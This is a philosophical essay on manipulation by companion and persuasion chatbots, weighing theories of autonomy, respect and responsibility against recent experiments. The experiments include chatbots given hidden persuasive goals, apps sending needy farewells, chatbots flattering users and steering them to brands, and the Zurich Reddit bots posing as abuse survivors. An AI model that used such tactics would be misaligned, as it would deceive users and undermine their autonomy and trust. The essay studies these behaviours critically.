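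Graff holds that online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain, unless something justifies it. The friend couldn't have predicted Alice's mood. The company either knew of the risk or should have known, so its wrong is a form of negligence. Graff's account doesn't require finding an intention in the company, its staff or the algorithm, which is an advantage because people often can't tell who has influenced them. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), remark that people manipulated online tend to feel confused, powerless or tired of the whole subject, whereas they might feel angry at or disappointed in a human manipulator.

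Graff also requires that the reasons people act on fit their broader commitments and plans. Talking to a companion for twenty minutes on a free evening needn't conflict with any plan. But if the user had resolved to spend less time online and see more of her friends, a companion that kept her talking night after night would be leading her to act for reasons that don't fit her plans.

It is less clear that negligence counts against premise (1). Someone sympathetic to Strawson could say that a careless company disrespects its users by giving too little weight to their standing, like the shopkeeper who thinks of a customer only as a sale. On this view, the company should have cared about its users' autonomy, but they have a complaint because it disrespected them. But a company can also be negligent because a conscientious employee made a mistake in a safety test. If users have a complaint then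 too, disrespect isn't the whole explanation. In either case, their complaint is against the company, not the chatbot.

### Can good reasons interfere with autonomy?

In the examples so far, the influence worked through guilt, tiredness or hurry. A chatbot that offers only good reasons seems to support self-government, since it gives people more to reflect on. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that rational persuasion can still be wrong unless something justifies it. To avoid disputes over definitions, they use only clear cases, in which someone intentionally changes another person's attitude solely by giving her reasons, and it changes because she recognises them.

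They list five features that can make influence wrong. Influence may interfere with autonomy, induce a mistake, treat someone as less than an equal, cause harm, or come from someone without the standing to exert it, meaning it isn't their place. They then describe three kinds of rational persuasion that can have such features.

A politician who tailors his message tells blue-collar voters about jobs but not about his support for gay rights. He mentions that support to a gay and lesbian group, leaving out his cuts to medical research. Everything he says may be true, but he omits whatever would lose him votes, so each audience gets a misleading picture.

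**Lack of standing.** Bertha is pregnant and unsure whether to have an abortion. She wants to think about it alone first. An influencer she follows, who has never heard of her, has posted persuasive arguments for one choice, and an algorithm puts them in her feed because her online activity suggests that she is deciding. Mitchell and Douglas build on Tsai's view that unrequested advice can intrude on someone's thinking. They add that it can be worse after she has decided, because it implies that she got it wrong.

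**Leading someone to a falsehood.** Daphne knows that the local shop is unexpectedly shut. She wants Charles to think it is open, so she tells him its usual hours and points out that nobody has mentioned a closure. He forms a false belief from true statements that are real evidence for it.

The internet makes all three easier because it holds vast amounts of material and lets people quickly reach large or precisely chosen audiences. Mitchell and Douglas are cautious about how much difference this makes, citing a study of the 2018 midterm elections in Texas in which targeted Facebook advertisements had almost no effect on overall turnout. But advertisements about abortion services raised women's turnout by 1.86 percentage points in competitive districts.

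A companion chatbot with a long record of its conversations could tailor its arguments to one person. Suppose it gives the opponent of the wind farm only the sound arguments most likely to move her, and leaves out equally sound ones about the effect on local birds. She may reason well about everything she hears and still end up more confident than she should be. Her loss of self-government doesn't depend on whether the chatbot has attitudes. Standing is less of a problem, because she has usually asked for the chatbot's view. A companion that raised the topic itself would be more like Bertha's influencer.

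Mitchell and Douglas leave open whether software itself can wrong people in these ways. A chatbot without intentions wouldn't meet their conditions for rational persuasion, but it could still omit half the evidence. A torn newspaper could omit it too, so here too the user has been wronged only if someone, or something, had a duty to give her a fair picture.

### McKenna on the marketplace of arguments

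Even if a chatbot treats each user fairly, it may damage the debate they all depend on. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) worries that AI will let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on to discuss moral and political issues. McKenna avoids the question of whether AI has intentions by treating it as a technology that its owners use to persuade people, as others have used radio and television.

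McKenna doesn't think that someone persuaded by a chatbot is being irrational. If it gives her good arguments for lower taxes and she becomes more sympathetic to the idea, she has responded to new evidence. The worry is about how many arguments chatbots can produce and who controls them, and it doesn't depend on AI being unusually persuasive. People need time and effort to develop arguments and get them published, whereas the owner of a chatbot can produce huge numbers of them in minutes. Because building such systems is expensive, only a few companies can do it at the highest level. Those companies could distort the range of arguments people hear even if they meant well and every argument was a good one.

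There are some reasons to be less pessimistic. McKenna notes that chatbots will argue for almost any side if asked, so they can help people find arguments they would otherwise miss. Some developers let anyone download their models, which makes it easier for others to compete. The danger is greatest if most people rely on the same few systems and don't ask for the other side.

### Monti on conversation without reciprocity

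Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, examines what happens inside the conversation as well as who controls it. Monti draws on Jürgen Habermas, who thinks people can justify moral norms only through real discussion, in which everyone can challenge what the others say. When we speak sincerely, we claim that what we say is true, that it is appropriate, and that we mean it, and we invite others to challenge those claims. Monti argues that chatbots can't stand behind such claims because they have no experience of the world, no place in a community and no inner life. They are "linguistic machines" that perform well in conversation without taking part as equals.

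Suppose a user wonders whether she wants a more ambitious career. Her chatbot companion keeps describing her present job as "settling", and she begins to see it that way. A friend who used the word could come to see that it was unfair and change how he thought about her life. Monti accepts that chatbots adapt to what users tell them, but denies that they reflect on their own values or can revise the rules their developers give them. The user may change her view of what she wants without any comparable change in the chatbot.

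This identifies something missing from the conversation, but its absence isn't obviously a wrong. A novel can also change how a reader describes her life without learning anything from her. Monti could reply that novels, unlike the machine, don't seem to listen. That difference is a good reason to tell users what they are talking to, but a user who already knows and finds the conversation useful may have no grounds for complaint.

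Monti's political argument is stronger. It uses C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value capture*, in which people replace their own richer version of a value with an institution's ready-made one, as when someone who cares about her health ends up caring only about her step count. If millions of people discuss their lives with a few chatbots, the companies and governments behind them could influence the words a society uses to decide what matters. Monti considers this a form of domination, which Philip Pettit defines as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices. Here the foreign will belongs to the institutions, and the chatbot only transmits it. But Monti also cites evidence that the values chatbots express are erratic and vary with context and language. This makes it harder for chatbots to push a society in one direction, unless their developers deliberately make them more consistent.

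### If the chatbot had only one user

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* distinguishes a structural approach from an interactional one, which looks at what particular interactions do to individuals. To tell which complaints belong to a user and which to the public, we can imagine a chatbot with only one user.

She could still complain about how the influence affected her. She could object that someone had released a product that exploited her guilt, that it had left out evidence she needed, or that it had given her advice she hadn't asked for on a private decision. She might also regret that the conversation wasn't reciprocal.

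McKenna's worry would disappear, since one person's conversations can't dominate a society's arguments. Monti's worry about a society's shared vocabulary would disappear too. Susser and colleagues make both kinds of complaint, because they think manipulation harms the person it influences and threatens democracy, which depends on citizens making independent decisions.

The public can have a serious complaint even if no individual user does. Suppose a company's chatbot talks to people in a thousand towns about wind farms. It gives everyone sound arguments on both sides, answers their objections and lets them decide. Each person may understand the issue better. But if they all hear the same selection of arguments, an objection that only a local farmer would have raised may not occur to anyone. The public would then have reason to want more variety, even though the chatbot had treated each person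 fairly.

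## What have experiments found about manipulation by chatbots and how users take it?

Many of the arguments so far depend on facts about chatbots and their users. For example, if chatbots often manipulate people without being told to, an account of manipulation that requires the makers to intend it will miss many cases. Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments on how chatbots affect people and how much people notice, although most of these experiments concern advice and politics rather than companionship.

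### Chatbots with a hidden goal

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They consider manipulation harmful in itself, even if it fails or leads to a good decision.

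Participants first gave their opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. Some then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly told to argue for one side. For one group, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a chatbot.

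A second language model then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had told the chatbot to persuade the user toward a goal but had not asked for manipulation. In a separate set of simulated conversations, the rate was 22.3% when the chatbot had a hidden goal and 1.9% when its task was to help the user reach a decision. This suggests that most of the uninstructed manipulation came from having a goal to pursue.

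These rates are rough. The checking model was right about 95% of clear examples, but it matched people's judgments on only 57% of a set with many borderline replies. It also assessed only the replies, although the definition requires manipulation to be deliberate, so Akbulut and colleagues measured something closer to what influence-centred accounts describe.

The table shows how many of the people who started on the other side ended up on the side the chatbot or cards favoured.

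| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investments, talking to a chatbot changed far more minds than reading cards did, but telling the chatbot to manipulate people made no clear further difference. On supplements, only the chatbot told to manipulate people did better than the cards. The supplement cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the products.

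Some people also changed what they did. About 39% of those who talked to the chatbot given only a goal agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. In the investment task, 60% risked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people gave money to a campaign group or paid for a trial of a supplement. The groups and products were fictitious, but participants didn't know this until afterwards.

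People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt. A chatbot might turn to guilt only when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires. But it is a reason to doubt that guilt caused most of the persuasion.

### What a needy goodbye does to people

The audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues is the closest real evidence for the goodbye case. The share of manipulative farewells ranged from 59% for PolyBuzz to 13.5% for Chai, excluding the wellness app, which had none. Chai had the lowest share apart from that app even though its developers had described a reward model for keeping users talking. Chai may have changed its methods by the time of the audit, but the result is a reason not to infer how a chatbot behaves from what its developers once rewarded.

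About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or roughly 8% of all farewells across the five apps, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. These replies came after only four exchanges in a new conversation, so they didn't depend on a long relationship with the user.

Because a language model had played the users in the audit, De Freitas and colleagues ran a separate experiment to see how people respond. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. On average, people stayed for 16 seconds after the friendly farewell, 42 seconds after Jessie said that she existed only for them and needed them, and 98 seconds after she said that there was one more thing she wanted to tell them.

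The needy reply therefore had an effect, but a much smaller one than the twenty minutes in the goodbye case. The setting was also artificial, because the researchers decided when people said goodbye, and some participants may not have been in a hurry to leave.

Curiosity explained why people stayed when Jessie had one more thing to say, and anger led people to send more messages, often to complain or correct her. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. Over half of those who received the needy reply answered politely, and some people tried to reassure the chatbot.

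The researchers had expected little guilt after a single conversation, and a user who has talked to the same companion for months might feel more. But if people stay out of politeness, the lonely goodbye may not work through guilt, even though it is usually described as a guilt trip. Barnhill's account would then count it as manipulation only if the user's response had some other fault. Politeness isn't obviously a fault, although politeness towards something that can't be offended may be as misplaced as guilt.

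In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies. They rated every manipulative reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The needy reply also made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. But the reply about one more thing, which had kept people longest, had neither effect, so people can apparently recognise a reply as manipulative without objecting to it much.

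### When a language model plays the user

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 language models across 1,000 invented scenarios, such as a user seeking emotional support or advice on what to buy. Each conversation lasted four turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, and a version of the same model scored the chatbot from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, even though it ranked above three of them on a general measure of ability, so more capable models aren't always more manipulative. Flattery was among the most common tactics. In 13,000 conversations, no model flatly denied a fact to make the user doubt themselves. Yue and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training discourages such blatant tactics and leaves subtler ones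 in place.

This benchmark doesn't show how chatbots behave by default either. Every scenario included a hidden instruction that set the chatbot's main objective, and DeepSeek's behaviour changed a lot when the researchers altered its instructions.

The simulated users also seem to have reacted differently from real ones. Emotional blackmail was the tactic most closely associated with the simulated user giving in, whereas the real people in the Google DeepMind experiments changed their minds less often when the chatbot appealed to guilt. The conversations had different aims, which may explain part of this. But each simulated user was also given a list of psychological weaknesses, and a model playing someone who fears rejection may give in because that seems to fit the role. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which tactics models use than of how those tactics affect people.

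### Changing minds with facts

A chatbot can persuade people without using manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues summarise two large political studies from 2025. In one, Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors found that chatbots were more persuasive mainly when they gave people more factual information, and that tailoring the message to the individual added little. Hause Lin and co-authors ran experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, and also found that chatbots persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

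*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects from AI persuasion on political behaviour as well as attitudes. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI is now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders when both communicate by text.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the most effective instructions from Hackenburg's study on 1,500 British adults. The instructions told the chatbot to argue from facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade anyone. After a conversation of two to six turns, support for the policy it favoured had risen by 12.6 points out of 100. The researchers chose issues on which people had proved fairly easy to persuade, so the effect on an average issue may be smaller.

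This chatbot concealed its purpose, although its individual statements, taken alone, would seem to be rational persuasion. The people it talked to might have weighed those statements differently if they had known it was selecting facts to support one side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this too.

### Does it help to know that it's an AI?

One group in the same experiment saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. European Union law now requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. The label made no real difference. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points among people who saw the label, and they found the chatbot no colder or more manipulative than people who saw no label did.

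This is probably because they already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who had seen no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite an earlier study in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more, but they weren't noticeably angrier. In every group, average anger stayed below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The group that saw the instructions became more critical of the campaign behind the chatbot, and more of them wanted it to face stronger penalties.

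So people's responses changed when they learned what the chatbot was trying to do, but not when they learned that it was a machine. This suggests that remembering they are talking to a machine may not be enough to protect users.

### How much of a mind do people see in a chatbot?

One reason people may not get angry at a chatbot is that they don't think there is anyone to be angry with. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate AI systems, animals, objects and other entities from 0 to 100. Each entity came with a picture and a two-sentence description. On average, participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

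They were more willing to hold it responsible. The researchers asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm someone, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. On the average of these two questions, ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat, and the companion chatbot Replika scored between a cat and a chimpanzee. Every AI scored well below a corporation.

Most people, then, don't seem to share Véliz's view that only something that can feel can be a moral agent. They gave corporations high scores for moral agency but rated them only slightly more capable of feeling than a robotic puppy. Still, the AI systems that seemed more capable of feeling also tended to get higher scores for moral agency, so people may think that feeling has some bearing on it.

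These ratings can't settle what chatbots owe anyone, and they may not show how users think, since someone who has just read two sentences about Replika may see it differently from someone who talks to it every night. The questions also didn't mention regard, and a person could hold a chatbot partly responsible for bad advice without thinking that it looked down on them.

Transcripts give a better idea of how people see a chatbot while they are talking to it. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) discusses conversations in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some of those who resisted complained that it believed whatever officials said or saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". They attributed a human failing to the chatbot, naivety, but not contempt.

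Users may react differently to companion chatbots. After the experiment with Jessie, some participants discussed her on Reddit, where they called her clingy and possessive and compared her to former friends and partners. These are complaints about how someone treats you, as Strawson's account would lead us to expect. But these participants chose to post about the experiment, so they may not be typical.

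### Do users notice manipulation?

In the Google DeepMind experiments, people's impression of whether a chatbot was on their side had little to do with whether it had been told to manipulate them. They rated how far they agreed that its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. On policy, the average was 3.64 out of 5 for the chatbot given a goal but no instructions to manipulate, and 3.50 for the one with those instructions. On investments the ratings were almost the same, and on supplements people rated the manipulative chatbot higher.

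In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) gave 150 people a way to flag manipulative replies while a chatbot helped them plan a trip and research a presentation. The researchers had the chatbot use tactics such as flattering the user and favouring certain brands. Eighty percent of participants flagged none of the replies that used them. Participants flagged flattery only 4% of the time, but followed the recommendations that came with it 77% of the time.

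Some of those who flagged nothing may have noticed a tactic and not bothered to report it. But the researchers' tests of several kinds of warning suggest that flagging manipulation and resisting it are quite separate. People who saw a short warning whenever the system detected a tactic followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people who saw no warnings. Yet they didn't flag more replies or report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Making people write a response to each warning didn't help further. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

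In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed interface. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone towards risky decisions when they wanted to manage their money. For about half of them, the interface labelled manipulative replies after the third turn. Users could also open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

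People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's objective without the interface, and 3.3 points with it. People without the interface also rated the chatbot's intentions more highly, at an average of 5.02 out of 7 compared with 3.51. This is a large difference, but people with the interface had more or less been told that the chatbot's intentions were bad. The experiment had no group that saw only a general warning, so we can't tell how much the detailed explanations added.

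Even with the labels, few people challenged the chatbot about what it was doing. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from users who had the interface. Users carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of the messages, disputed what the chatbot had said in 28.4%, and questioned its motives or told it to stop manipulating them in only 4.6%. Less than 1% of the messages were hostile.

Such an interface would be hard to add to existing companion apps, because it relied on a plan of tactics that the researchers had told the chatbot to make before writing each reply. Two human readers who tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's answers hardly matched theirs.

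### How the rival accounts fare

These experiments are a problem for the feeling account, which holds that an act is disrespectful only when the user feels disrespected. On that account, most of the participants have no complaint, because they noticed nothing or didn't mind what they noticed. Even those who had read the chatbot's instructions to conceal its goal weren't particularly angry.

How much the user knows is a problem for the reasonable-user account, because people judged the same kind of reply quite differently depending on whether they had been told what the chatbot was doing, and neither group was unreasonable. This should be less of a problem for the public-meaning account, which doesn't depend on what a particular user knows. But if careful readers often disagree about which tactic a reply contains, its public meaning may not be clear enough to settle whether it is disrespectful.

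An account that requires a chatbot's makers to intend the manipulation would exclude the tactics in the 8.8% of replies, because the researchers hadn't asked for them. Baron's account fits these cases better, because it doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation itself, and the researchers did intend the chatbot to change people's minds. These experiments are therefore good evidence of manipulation that nobody planned in detail, but they provide much less evidence of manipulation that serves no one's goal. The apps in the farewell audit might provide some, but we don't know where their needy replies came from.

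Influence-centred accounts have the considerable advantage of covering manipulation that users overlook. The apps' needy replies to users' goodbyes do keep people talking, but we don't know why the apps produce them, so we can't yet tell whether they meet the condition that Pepp and her co-authors propose.

Tarsney's account is the easiest to test. It depends on whether people would endorse their choices after getting more information and time to think. Smith and colleagues ran a similar test when they told participants about the chatbot's hidden aim. Both groups then thought less of its advice, including those who had already seen the warnings. This is some evidence of manipulation in Tarsney's sense, although a few minutes of debriefing gave participants far less than all the relevant information.

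The results also complicate the view of Susser and his co-authors that hidden influence especially threatens autonomy because people can't take account of what they haven't noticed. The short warnings helped people resist manipulation even though those who were warned recognised no more of it than anyone else. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which people correctly saw that an assistant was steering their shopping but still often chose the product it promoted. If that is common, a user who notices that the lonely goodbye is making her want to stay may have no more control over whether she stays than one who doesn't notice.

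## Whom can a manipulated user hold to account?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers had given the chatbot its goal, so the people it manipulated had someone to complain to. Users of an ordinary companion app may not know whether anyone intended what the chatbot said. Even if the chatbot can't wrong them, the people who built, trained or run it may have done so. Anyone who gives this answer accepts the conclusion of the argument about the goodbye case, but still has to explain what those people did wrong if none of them knew about the chatbot's message.

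### Respect that comes from the makers

In *What does it mean for a robot to be respectful?* (2022), Dina Babushkina accepts that a robot can't respect anyone, but argues that it can literally be respectful. A robot is respectful if and only if principles govern its dealings with people and those principles reflect its designers' and operators' respect for persons. Babushkina understands such respect as a commitment to the core values that make someone a person, including intellect, autonomy and personal integrity.

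Suppose a hospital robot knocks and waits before it enters a patient's room. On this view, the robot is respectful if its designers programmed it to do this because they cared about patients' privacy. It isn't respectful if they added the knock only because it impressed hospital managers at trade fairs, even though patients hear the same knock. Good intentions aren't enough, because a designer who cares about privacy but forgets to program the knock hasn't made a respectful robot.

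On a matching account of disrespect, a robot would be disrespectful if its dealings with people reflected disrespect on the part of the humans behind it. Failing to be respectful would not be enough. If the designer forgets to make the robot knock, the robot's behavior reflects nobody's disrespect, so the robot is neither respectful nor disrespectful.

On this account, the chatbot is disrespectful in the planned version of the goodbye case because the staff's disrespect for users shaped its reply. The user's complaint is against the staff, and calling the chatbot disrespectful only describes how their disrespect reached her. In the noticed and unnoticed versions, nobody at the company knew about the reply, so the chatbot would be disrespectful only if an earlier decision, such as rewarding long conversations, already showed disrespect for users. That decision may not have shown disrespect,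 because staff might have assumed that people talk longer when they are enjoying themselves, which is often true.

### The engineer who didn't foresee it

The engineer in Cardiff University's post, whose recommender unexpectedly learned to hook people with extremist videos, made a similar assumption about viewing time. On the account derived from Babushkina's, the recommender isn't disrespectful, at least at first. The post identifies the algorithm itself as the manipulator, but says that companies have to take appropriate precautions before releasing such algorithms. The manipulator and the party responsible can be different, just as an owner who lets a dog off the lead is responsible if it bites someone.

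What the company is accountable for depends on what its staff knew and when. Suppose users write in a month after the launch to say they hate the videos but can't stop watching them. The engineer sees that viewing figures are up and changes nothing. The engineer is now indifferent to what users want for themselves, like the shopkeeper who notices that his customer wants to leave and carries on regardless. Babushkina's definition covers the people who operate a system as well as those who design it, so the recommender has become disrespectful even though its code hasn't changed.

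Now suppose that nobody writes in, and a conscientious engineer forgets to check what the recommender is showing people. Users still have a complaint about this negligence if the company owed them that check. The users whom the recommender hooked have a special complaint, even though the company was equally careless towards everyone, including people who only ever saw cooking videos. Similarly, a drunk driver endangers everyone on the road, but he wrongs the cyclist he forces off it in a way that he doesn't wrong the others. Even if she is unhurt, she can demand an apology that they can't.

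Negligence requires that someone could have foreseen the problem. Companies that reward engagement will find it increasingly hard to claim they couldn't. OpenAI has publicly explained how changes to its training made ChatGPT flatter people, and anyone who runs a companion app can read the audit of farewells by De Freitas and his colleagues. But a careful company could test thousands of farewells, retrain its chatbot and still miss a plea to stay that appears only in unusual conversations. If nobody at the company was indifferent or negligent, a user who receives that plea doesn't seem to have a complaint against anyone there.

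### Words that nobody stands behind

Philosophers call it a *responsibility gap* when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible, but nobody is a fair target. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, takes an early example from Andreas Matthias. A lift that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or controlled this, because the lift had adjusted its own program as it learned. Critics of the idea reply that such episodes are accidents, for which nobody has to be responsible.

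Löhr thinks this reply fails for chatbots because speaking to someone creates directed duties even when no one makes a promise. If a friend tells you the bank is open on Sundays and it isn't, she owes you an explanation. So when a chatbot seems to promise or state something, we expect someone to owe the user something.

Several philosophers, including Philip Nickel, think the user can hold the person or company behind the chatbot to account. They treat the chatbot as a proxy, much like a lawyer who speaks for a client. Löhr agrees that this works for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But Löhr imagines a future Alexa that adapts to each household and comes with a warning that it will make mistakes while it learns. You ask it to turn the oven on at six, it agrees, and you come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians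 find no fault. According to Löhr, Amazon has supplied a working product and isn't responsible for your cold dinner, and resenting the engineers would make no sense.

Löhr concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility so that some chatbots are responsible for what they say, or accept that they don't really make promises or statements, which leaves us with no words for what they do. Löhr prefers to extend the idea.

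A company's lack of control doesn't by itself remove its responsibility, which is a problem for the case against proxies. A shop can't predict every mistake a trainee will make behind the counter, but if he promises to keep a coat for you until Friday, the shop has to keep it. A sign saying he is still learning might lower what customers can expect. But if the sign is clear enough to release the shop, it is doubtful that you received a promise at all.

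The proxy view does have trouble with the lonely goodbye, because a company can't be lonely on its chatbot's behalf the way it can keep a coat or refund an order. In the planned version, we could say the staff lied to the user through a character. In the other versions, nobody at the company was trying to tell her anything, so Löhr seems to be right that no human stands behind the words.

Mallory's fictionalism offers a way out of the dilemma by letting us say that, in a game of make-believe, someone has told the user that they will be lonely. It doesn't follow that the chatbot takes responsibility for that statement. Our need for someone to hold responsible can't make a chatbot capable of owing people anything, either.

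### The Zurich experiment

People had no such trouble finding someone to blame for an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. In April 2025 the moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used language models to take part. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* says that the AI accounts made more than 1,700 comments over several months on the forum, which has 3.8 million members.

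The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the moderators' announcement. The accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers used one language model to infer members' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that another could tailor its arguments to them. The university's ethics commission had authorised values-based arguments, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it first.

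The researchers pointed out in their defence that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views. They had checked every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, and they thought revealing the use of AI would have made the study impossible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but said the topic was important enough to justify it.

Marshall's distinction between removing disrespect and outweighing it helps assess this defence. People who invite strangers to change their minds have agreed to persuasion, which removes some of the disrespect. But these members had agreed to it under rules that banned undisclosed AI, and hadn't agreed to be profiled. The importance of the research could at best outweigh the remaining disrespect.

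The moderators also objected that the researchers had targeted people personally and without consent in "a decidedly human space". They added that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one moderator says the researchers crossed a line by manipulating members when they could have just observed them.

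One reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article argued that the use of AI didn't matter, because the words had the same effect whoever wrote them and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. But a pseudonym only hides a name, and someone who writes that he survived abuse is offering his experience as evidence, which is worthless if nobody had the experience. Another reader said they could change their mind online only if they felt they were talking to a person.

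The ethics commission told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that, in the researchers' view, the bot had done little harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, disagreed and called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University lab, worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people. Even if the commission was right about harm, much of the moderators' complaint would still stand, because it concerned what the researchers did to people without asking them.

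The critics blamed people and institutions. The moderators asked the researchers and the university to apologise, but demanded nothing from the language models that had written the comments. The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's top lawyer was considering legal action against the researchers, and that the university said the results would not be published. Reddit also permanently banned the accounts, according to BGR, but this only deprived the people using them of a tool.

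This is what we would expect if people were responsible for the wrong, but the experiment is an easy case because the researchers chose the goal, arranged the profiling and read each comment. Whatever led a language model to claim to be a survivor of rape, the researchers let the claim stand, so we can reasonably say that they deceived members through the accounts. Members also thought they were talking to people, so their anger doesn't show how they would feel about something they knew was a chatbot.

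### Is it ever fitting to resent a chatbot?

In a post on the Blog of the APA, Williams considers whom we are angry with when a machine upsets us. When a supermarket checkout keeps locking up, this mostly reflects the shop's interest in preventing theft, even if Williams's honesty seems to be in doubt. Irritation with LinkedIn's notifications seems to be directed at both the app and the many people who designed it. When ChatGPT upsets us, Williams thinks we may be responding to the technology itself, because its creators don't directly determine what it writes. Williams isn't convinced that such reactions are irrational.

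A user can be wary of a clinging chatbot, or fed up with it, without making any mistake, because fear fits a danger and frustration fits an obstacle whether or not anyone is to blame. Resentment, as Strawson understood it, also involves the thought that someone owed you better treatment, so it fits a chatbot only if the chatbot can owe people something. Véliz would deny that anything unable to feel can do so, while Antill's argument about love suggests that a lack of consciousness wouldn't be enough to make resentment a mistake. Resentment would be easier to justify if a chatbot let some users leave because of the reasons they gave, seemed to understand why those reasons mattered, and then ignored the same reasons from someone else.

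Resentment may change how a system behaves, but that doesn't make it fitting. A user who snaps at her AI companion may find that it stops pleading for the evening. Similarly, if a vending machine released a drink whenever someone shouted at it, people would have a good reason to shout, but that wouldn't show that the machine had treated anyone badly.

A user who learns more may find a better target for her resentment. She can resent the staff if they planned the goodbye, or the managers if they ignored complaints about it. If everyone involved took reasonable care, she may have grounds for annoyance but not for resentment.

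### What is a chatbot's apology worth?

If the user tells her companion that it made her feel guilty, it will probably say sorry. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, 2025) argues that this is at most a *rote* apology, like a bank's recorded apology for keeping you on hold. The paper contrasts it with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical* apology, in which someone acknowledges what happened, accepts blame that is rightly theirs, feels sorrow or guilt, and commits to not doing it again. Smith lists twelve such features as an ideal, and many sincere apologies lack some of them.

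In one example from Magnus and colleagues, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130, without saying what the question was. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, and only then asked about the topic. People sometimes apologise this readily to smooth things over, without admitting to anything in particular. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology means even less, because a chatbot doesn't want to smooth things over.

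They also argue that an apology requires beliefs about oneself. If you hear someone say "I am angry", you understand that the words are about the speaker, not you. A chatbot learns to write "I apologise" from people who were talking about themselves, and repeating their words doesn't give it beliefs about its own conduct.

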